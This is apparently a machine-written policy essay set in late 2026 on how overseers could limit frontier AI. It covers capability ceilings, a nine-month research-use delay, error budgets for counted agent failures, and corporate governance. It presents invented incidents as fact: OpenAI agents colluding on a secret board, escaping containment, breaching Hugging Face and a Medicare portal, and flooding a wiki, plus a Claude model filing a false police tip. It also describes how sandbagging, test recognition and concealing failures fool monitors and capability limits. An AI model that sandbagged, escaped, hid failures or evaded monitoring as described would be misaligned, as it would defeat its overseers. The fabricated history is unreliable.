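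For simplicity, ptd assumes that danger doubles every 5 points, while admitting that this is inaccurate. A model at 205 points would then be about 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra. ptd proposes that companies commit a quarter of their computing to safety by the time they reach 205. This is a threshold rather than a cap, and ptd concedes that it is not enough, but it has the advantage that a company might agree to it.

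An overseer can allow for random error by setting the permitted score below the real limit. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a model has to score at least 4.1 points below the real limit before the overseer can be 95 percent confident that it complies. This margin sets the developer back by about three and a half months of progress.

The developer could recover most of it by testing the same model five times and submitting the lowest result, which would be 2.9 points too low on average. The overseer therefore needs to see every test or run the tests itself.

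### Models that look weaker than they are

Companies usually want high scores, which attract customers, but a ceiling on measured capability would make them want low ones. An auditor could compare the score a company reports to its regulator with the one it advertises, but only for models the company sells.

A developer could train a model to do badly on tests, or the model might do so without anyone intending it. A margin for random error gives little protection against deliberate underperformance, which researchers call "sandbagging". Suppose a model with a true score of 169 recognises 80 percent of the hard benchmark's tasks as tests, and deliberately fails half of the recognised tasks it could have solved. Its result falls from 71 to 43 percent, which corresponds to a score of 157. The 12-point difference is equivalent to about ten months of progress.

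Models can often recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. Given one random example of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for random guessing. Both models and people did better when the transcript showed an AI agent carrying out a task than when it showed a chat. This is a problem for an overseer who wants to measure research ability, because the natural tests for it are long agent tasks.

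The study asked the models directly, so it shows that they could recognise tests, but it doesn't show whether they would behave differently in one. Its models are also well over a year old. In July 2026 a former METR researcher told Axios that models were cheating more and learning to tell when someone was evaluating them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

In a second experiment, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether researchers could detect models that sandbag, or underperform on purpose. One team trained five models, some of which would sandbag under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Studying the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Methods that examine a model's internal activity looked more promising, but the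 first team could train its models in ways that undermined these methods.

Further training worked much better. A single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models to their full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for enforcing a ceiling than for an investigation, because an overseer can apply the limit to the score after training without deciding why it rose.

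The AI Futures Project recommends much the same thing. Auditors would train a model further on AI research tasks before testing it, and would use AI to search the company's own research for signs that someone had taught the model to underperform. The project thinks sandbagging would probably be detectable. The experiment supports the extra training more than it supports this optimism about detection. The experiment also used models that people had trained to sandbag on tasks with known answers, and there are no correct demonstrations to train on for a research problem that nobody has solved.

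Keeping tests private also helps. If the developer never sees the questions, it can't train a model on them or teach it to fail those specific questions. But a model might still recognise an unfamiliar test by its style, so privacy protects better against memorised answers than against a model recognising that it's being tested.

All of these replies need time and access. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Many share one connection that limits how many questions they can ask, and nobody can retrain a model through it.

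Even an accurate score goes out of date because, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, what a model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the software around it. More computation also improves performance. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested models on simulated attacks against computer networks. Letting the models process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million improved their performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A tester who uses little computation will therefore understate what the model can do for a customer who uses much more. An overseer can test with generous computation and the best available tools, and retest when better tools appear, but this makes testing considerably more expensive.

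### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project has also proposed a rule that mostly avoids scores. Companies could use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. Customers could still use the newest models, but companies could not immediately use them to build their successors.

The project expects this to delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or to shape the next model to share its goals. The public would probably also get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give people outside the company more time to react.

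A rule based on training dates is easier to check than a ceiling on measured capability, because training dates are recorded in logs and capability scores are only estimates. Faster AI progress, which is likely if AI speeds up AI research, would also affect the two limits differently.

| | Best score rises 14 points a year | Best score rises 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-point measurement error is worth | 4.3 months of progress | 2.1 months |
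| A nine-month lag is worth | 10.5 points | 21 points |
| A ceiling 10 points above today's best model binds after | 8.6 months | 4.3 months |

When the pace of progress doubles, an error of a given size amounts to less time, but the overseer also has half as long to notice it before models reach the ceiling. The nine-month rule then holds research back by more points without anyone having to revise it. Part of that effect cancels out, because companies doing research with older models should progress more slowly. The AI Futures Project argues that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would give up little by accepting the rule, since they should expect it to change little.

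Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include a similar speed limit. He suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment. The AI Futures Project modelled both, as reported by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
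|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delay to the second milestone is longer than the wait because slower research at each stage also delays the next one.

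Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody would have to measure capability. A pure date rule needs no such measurement, but it would stop a company from replacing an old research model with a new one that was no more capable but much safer. elifland and romeo mention a compromise in which a company may use a newer model if it is no more capable than those it had trained by the cut-off date. That would help with safety, but it would again require a capability score.

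Defining the date is complicated because developers keep adjusting a model after its main training. If every adjustment resets the date, a small security fix makes a useful model unavailable for nine months, but if none does, a company can keep improving an old model and claim its original date.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a neater starting point. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact internal numbers, and the clock starts on that day. Any later change to the model gives a different fingerprint. Her wait would be shorter, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, and the auditor could release a particular version early in an emergency.

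The fingerprint proves when a version of the model existed, but not which version did a given piece of research. To check that, an auditor could compare the filing date with the job logs that Dean and Larsen propose, which would also show when each model ran. According to Lifland, the auditor would also have to rule out that the company ran a restricted model on hidden chips, had an outside customer do research with it and bring back the results, or used a rival's newest model. A rule that also held models back from customers would block much of this outside use, but it would considerably harm the customers.

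A model's age is also less closely tied to danger than its ability is. A model that behaved badly in every safety test could start doing research once its nine months were over, unless another rule stopped it. An old model given new tools becomes more capable, but its date stays the same. A fixed ceiling would not let the dangerous model through just because time had passed, but it would become harder to sustain as other countries caught up. The AI Futures Project thinks a single country could maintain a permanent ceiling on research models only if the ceiling were fairly high.

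### What counts as AI research

Any limit on AI doing AI research needs a definition of that research. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether the definition would include a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Without a clear definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. Amodei describes the same difficulty at Anthropic, which has for years used AI to write data-filtering code and speed up calculations on its chips. At the other extreme would be a model that builds its successor without any human involvement, and there is no obvious place to draw the line between the two.

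Companies can't easily avoid the question by keeping AI out of their research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was already increasingly integral to research at leading companies in January 2026.

The best reply is to accept a rough boundary and make it too wide. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, do this for limits on computing. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, and they note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. A broad definition does less harm under the nine-month rule than under a ban, because if an auditor wrongly classifies a routine coding job as AI research, the company can still give the job to an older model.

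annawang's version goes further and largely removes the need to define research. Until the wait is over, the company may use a new model internally only for safety testing. An auditor would then have to distinguish testing from other work, which seems easier than distinguishing research that improves capabilities from research that does not. The AI Futures Project would also like to exempt safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Without them, safety researchers would have to study the newest models with the help of older ones.

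Westover and Sheffield can ignore activities that use little computing, because their definition is meant for a limit on computing. Ignoring them is less safe under the nine-month rule. An employee who is testing a new model might ask it for a better training method, read the answer and try it the next day with an approved model. The logs would show only a few seconds of use, which an auditor would be much less likely to notice than a thousand copies of the new model running experiments for a week.

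Lorica also doubts that waits of three to nine months would reveal much, since public use may not expose the risks of giving a model access to a company's research tools and training systems. He is probably right about public use. Auditors could test the model with copies of those tools during the wait, but the nine-month rule by itself doesn't require anyone to.

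## Limits on counted failures in deployment

AI agents misbehave often enough that an overseer can count their failures. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, and each attempt at a task is a run. In some runs the agent deletes a file without permission, or reports that a test passed without running it. An overseer could cap the share of runs that contain such a failure and check within days whether the agents stayed under the cap, which nobody can do for a cap on the probability of a catastrophe. Software companies already manage their services under this kind of limit.

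### The error budget

According to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, which describes how Google keeps its services running, 100 percent is the wrong reliability target for nearly everything except things like pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Google therefore picks a lower target and treats the difference from 100 percent as an error budget. A service with a 99.9 percent target may fail 0.1 percent of the time, or 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month, the figure in Google's *Availability Table*.

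Google's services rarely go down everywhere at once, so the company usually measures the share of requests that succeed, as Google's *Embracing Risk* explains. In *Example Error Budget Policy*, Thurgood (2018) gives the example of a game service that may return 1,000 errors if it receives a million requests in four weeks.

While the service stays within its budget, the team can keep releasing new versions. If the service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until it is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget requires an investigation. Thurgood attributes about 70 percent of outages to changes, so the halt removes the main cause of failure. It also gives developers a selfish reason to be careful, because a sloppy release can delay their next one.

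Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes a budget that resets every month, so a team could use up 43 minutes on the last evening of one month and another 43 the next morning. Thurgood's rolling four-week window prevents this, as "any four successive quarters" did in Unilever's mandate.

### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose an overseer requires 99.9 percent of an agent's runs to be free of forbidden, deceptive or harmful actions. The calculation that gave 299 clean company-months for a 1 percent monthly risk of catastrophe also gives the number of clean runs needed to show this with 95 percent confidence:

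n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

That is 2,995 runs, which a product with 100,000 runs a day completes in about 43 minutes.

Few agents will have a perfect record, so the overseer also needs a pass mark. With the marks below, an agent whose true failure rate is exactly the permitted rate has less than a 5 percent chance of not passing.

| Runs in a random sample | Failures expected at 1 in 1,000 | Most failures allowed | Chance that an agent with twice the permitted rate passes |
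|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 15 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 117 | under 0.1% |

Bank supervisors' yearly backtest passes a model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate about 44 percent of the time. An AI overseer could detect a doubled failure rate far more reliably from one day's runs of a popular product.

This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, which is not true of agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If 3,000 clean runs came from 30 teams of 100 agents, and each team behaved as one, the overseer would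 have only 30 independent observations, and up to 9.5 percent of teams could still be cheating.

Google's remedy, a halt on releases, also needs changing. It works when new releases cause most failures, but it leaves a faulty model running if customers are already using it. Google's advice for a bad release is to restore the previous version before diagnosing the problem, and this suits AI agents better.

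### What Gray Swan measured

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and Gray Swan has published its results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

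| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with freely downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate is eight times a budget of 1 in 1,000. GPT-6.2 Astra might still meet that budget in everyday use, where most tasks probably offer fewer chances to cheat than a test designed to measure cheating. It might also cheat more often in everyday use than in the test, since models can often tell when they are being tested.

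The tracker easily separates the best models from the worst, but it is too small to enforce a tight limit. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A perfect score on a test of 125 runs, five in each of 25 scenarios, would show only that the failure rate was below about 2.4 percent.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private. According to Faisal, it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A regulator who wants to base a legal limit on the tracker should find out how much of Gray Swan's income comes from the companies it ranks.

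### Incidents and how long they took to surface

Real incidents are more direct evidence of harm than test results are, but published counts depend on what companies find and choose to disclose. OpenAI's agents began colluding on a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they swapped notes on a secret message board through May and June and worked out how to reach the internet. Staff noticed the escape and cleaned up the system, but the agents broke out again two days later without anyone noticing. OpenAI shut them down only after they had broken into Hugging Face in July.

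Agents had also been filling DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site, with messages since mid-May. Outside researchers published their findings on 4 September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had known for weeks and explained its silence by calling the episode "similar to the ones we'd shared". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had already refused to answer when members of Congress asked whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face breach.

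On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six case reports. A month later it disclosed four more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI classed two of these as critical, but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

Anthropic's cases include four in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies largely attributed the incidents to small operational mistakes that let agents online and to tasks so difficult that the agents cheated. The table also includes two cases from other press reports, one in Australia (Information Age) and one in Philadelphia (The Business Times).

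| What the agents did | When | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents filled DseWiki with messages | From mid-May | 4 September |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July | 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed it |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | September, when the government heard |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | July | About two months later |

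The victim made the quickest disclosure. A four-week budget would not work with delays like those in the other disclosures, because a failure from June that surfaces in September falls outside the current window. An overseer should therefore count each failure in the period when someone finds it.

Incident-reporting laws supply part of the count, but they have a similar weakness. California gives a large developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives 72 hours. Both deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that takes a long time to discover one can still report it on time. The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the DseWiki episode fits neither category cleanly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

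### What counts as one failure

The DseWiki episode could count as one failure or as about 17,000, the number of posts reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Even in a controlled test, the failure rate depends on what is counted. The UK AI Security Institute repeated one cybersecurity task 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, according to TIC's en la Web's *Los agentes de OpenAI y Anthropic ya mintieron en una prueba* (2026). That is a failure rate of 8 percent if each run with an unauthorised action counts as one failure, or about 16 failures per 100 runs if each action counts.

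Counting runs with at least one forbidden action seems better than counting incidents, because a company could merge a thousand similar failures into one incident. If a thousand agents misbehave together, the count should rise by a thousand, even though the overseer has learned about only one underlying fault.

The count also depends on whether a failure must cause harm to be included. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. An automatically written OECD entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), describes unauthorised access to two companies but states that no direct harm had occurred yet. A limit that counted only harmful failures would have missed many of the failures in 2026.

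Thurgood's policy lets a team keep working on new features when load tests or hired hackers have used up the budget. The exemption makes sense for a game, but an AI developer who copied it could exclude the Hugging Face breach from its count because the breach began in a test. If an agent reaches a real system, the failure should count, whatever the developer was doing at the time.

A developer can also lower an agent's failure rate by adding easy runs. If the agent fails in 10 of 1,000 difficult runs, its rate is 1 percent. Adding 9,000 trivial runs without a failure lowers the rate to the permitted 0.1 percent, although the failures still harmed 10 people. Separate budgets for different kinds of work would prevent this. The overseer may also want to cap total failures, because a product with 10 million runs a day could meet a limit of 1 failure per 1,000 runs and still fail 10,000 times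 a day.

Failures also differ in severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports, of which an AI classifier rated 41 percent negligible, 38 percent minor, 17 percent significant and 3.4 percent severe. A severity-weighted budget requires deciding how many minor failures equal one severe failure, and that decision can reverse a ranking. Suppose one developer has 100 minor failures and another has 10 minor and 3 severe ones. If a severe failure counts as 10 minor ones, the second developer looks better, with 40 points against 100. If it counts as 100, the second looks worse, with 310 points. Data can't determine the right weight, so the overseer has to choose it before seeing any developer's results.

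### Failures that nobody finds

A web server usually records a failed request automatically. An agent that lies about its work leaves a record that looks like success, and someone has to read it closely to notice the lie. A developer can therefore lower its failure count by searching less. Suppose the limit is 0.1 percent of runs and an agent fails in 0.3 percent. If the developer's monitoring catches a quarter of the failures, it reports 0.075 percent and passes. A competitor with an equally flawed agent and perfect monitoring reports 0.3 percent and has to stop releasing products.

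Better monitoring is possible but imperfect. The UK AI Security Institute measures cheating with an AI monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Monitors also raise false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5 percent of clean runs, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 50 false alarms, more than the 30 real failures in this example. People would have to check the flagged runs before counting them as failures.

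OpenAI has tried checking users' reactions for signs that a model had failed them, reasoning that some failures appear only in real use. This could find many failures that tests miss, but it probably wouldn't find the deleted file in Gray Swan's example, because the user got the extra space they wanted and it was the other team that lost the file.

An auditor can estimate how much the developer misses by searching the same runs separately. If the developer finds a failures, the auditor finds b, and m appear on both lists, the total is roughly

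N = ab / m

Suppose the developer finds 40 failures, the auditor finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60. Together they have found 50 different failures, so about 10 remain unfound. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If the same deception fools both, the true total is higher than the estimate.

An auditor could also plant known failures in a developer's logs and measure what share the developer's monitoring catches. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) similarly builds loopholes into test tasks so that software can detect when an agent exploits one, without a human or AI judge.

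The overseer can also change the incentive by giving more weight to failures that outsiders discover. If outsiders find one in five of the failures that a developer conceals, each of those has to count more than five times as much as a failure the developer reports itself. Otherwise, concealing failures uses up no more of the error budget, on average, than reporting them. American aviation regulators go further and generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA. The overseer of an error budget can't be quite that lenient, since every failure the developer reports brings it closer to a halt.

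### Whether small failures predict large ones

Counting small failures does little to help an overseer prevent catastrophes unless the two are connected. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the American insurance official Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the small accidents would reduce the large ones too.

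Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that those with a record of lesser injuries were more likely to have a later death. But Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that deaths in Finnish construction tended to fall when the rate of other accidents rose. Reporting might explain part of that result, if safer employers record more of their minor accidents.

The standard warning against relying on counted failures is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people after the company had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. In 2007, an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that this was a mistake. Injury rates mostly reflect accidents such as slips and falls, which have little to do with whether a tower overflows with flammable liquid.

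For AI, there is some evidence of a common cause. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. Both results suggest that cheating can be a general tendency rather than a flaw in one task, but neither measures how often it leads to a disaster.

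METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and five in which it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. It includes none of the worst cases, in which an agent effectively disables its monitors or erases the evidence from its logs. An agent capable of doing that might also avoid small failures that would give it away, so a falling count could mean that agents are becoming safer or that they are hiding more. More capable models could also do more damage even if they cheat no more often, according to a warning from the UK institute reported by The Decoder.

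The mining and refinery evidence suggests counting small failures that share a cause with the feared disaster. For a loss of control, these include bypassing access restrictions, concealing actions and interfering with monitoring. Clumsy answers to customers belong in a separate budget, so that a drop in them cannot offset a rise in concealment. Some failures, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring, should have no allowance because even one in a million runs is too many. Google's engineers exempt pacemakers from error budgets for the same reason.

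## Who sets an AI limit, who checks it and what a breach triggers

If an agent switches off its own monitoring, someone has to order the developer to stop using the agent. Pension trustees have that kind of power over a fund manager, and Unilever's trustees used it to dismiss Mercury. At an AI company, that power is divided among several bodies, most of which belong to the company.

### What trustees have that AI overseers lack

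Trustees write the mandate, and the manager can't change it without their consent. The trustees can withdraw the money without first proving anything in court. They also owe legal duties to the fund's members, who can sue if the trustees neglect those duties.

A company's board can do some of this. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors over that balance, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm don't own enough shares to sue.

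A board may also be unable to use its powers. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal right to remove him, but the company needed its staff, who could withdraw their labor much as trustees can withdraw money.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. They resemble a pension fund's trustees, except that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The trustees also act through the directors they choose rather than setting risk limits themselves.

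The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025. This is probably the closest equivalent at any AI company to a trustee's power to withdraw money from a manager. But the foundation owned about a quarter of the business after that year's restructuring, so a halt that lowered OpenAI's value would shrink the foundation's endowment. Pension trustees would have the same conflict if their fund owned a quarter of the firm that managed its money.

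| Overseer | Whom it answers to | Control over the limit | Strongest step it can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension trustees | The fund's members | Write it | Take the money away |
| Anthropic's board | Shareholders, balanced against a public purpose | Approves the company's policy | Replace the chief executive or stop a project |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust's stated purpose | Indirect, through directors | Replace the directors it chose |
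| OpenAI Foundation | Its charitable mission | Indirect, through directors and its safety committee | Halt a release or replace the board |
| California's attorney general | The public | None, because developers write their own frameworks | Seek a fine |

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 13 minutes.

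European law is stricter. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the AI Act's duties for developers of the largest models have applied since August 2025. The Act also lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore has something like a trustee's power to withdraw, at least within Europe, but it still has no numerical limit that developers can use to determine in advance how much risk is too much.

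### Limits that a company can rewrite

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, since replaced, let the board approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a much weaker check than requiring the Trust's consent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, but the developer doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change.

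There are good reasons to let companies revise these policies. A rule that froze the original wording, for example, would have stopped Anthropic from clarifying its threshold for faster AI research in April. An overseer could allow changes that tighten a limit and require outside approval for those that loosen it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a similar system in which a regulator would set minimum standards and update them on a fixed cycle. Technical requirements could change as the science improved, but the margin of safety could never fall below the previous cycle's.

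Companies also decide whether they have reached their own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was a doubling of the pace of progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in a private version, where its central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speed-up was more than twofold.

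In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. METR, which read the private version of the report, calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

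METR's own assessment, published the same day, shows that a figure of 1.97 is weak evidence that the true rate is below 2. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If the errors are proportional and as wide as the confidence interval implies, an overseer would need an estimate of about 1.54 or lower to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 2.

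It also matters whether the threshold counts every cause of faster progress or only AI's contribution. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, AI alone accounts for a pace of about 1.8 times the original. A threshold of double the original pace would then be reached if it counts every cause, but not if it counts only AI's contribution. Unilever and Mercury had a similar dispute over a number that nobody had defined in writing.

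On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows either basis. Anthropic deserves credit for this cautious reading, but it wrote the threshold, measured the speed-up and chose the announcement date.

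### A six-week delay

Twenty days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph, in which he moves the start from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and attributed it to a higher standard of alignment and security that the company had decided to require for its next generation of models.

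He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports a model in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the AI Futures Project thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the delayed AI system can use the results.

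Both men could be right, because a company can give up a valuable commercial lead and still gain the public very little time. The forecast also leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If it makes the model's weights much harder to steal, the delay may be worth far more than three days. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post, says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work.

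The delay is a weak limit, though, because Anthropic chose the standard and the length of the wait, and can end the wait when it likes. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but he doesn't give a figure that would lead it to that conclusion. If an investment manager said this, trustees would ask for a figure in the mandate.

### Evaluators inside the building

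In September 2026 Amodei promised "embedded evaluators", outsiders with desks, badges and company laptops who would be free to publish what they found. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that METR had begun. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

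Six METR employees received equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require certain redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors and sets rules on cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

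The four have quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Within that run it sets its own priorities.
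- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may help make OpenAI's models safer, but an evaluator that writes mainly for the developer's staff is more like a consultant than an auditor.

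The terms on publication also vary:

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic | One internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and staff, over eleven weeks | Any information that isn't public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, and anything staff say that OpenAI won't attest to and Apollo can't establish independently |
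| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Transluce can study at least one internal-only model but can't tell the public what it finds. This restriction is serious because a developer's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. If AI is speeding up research, that model may be doing some of the work.

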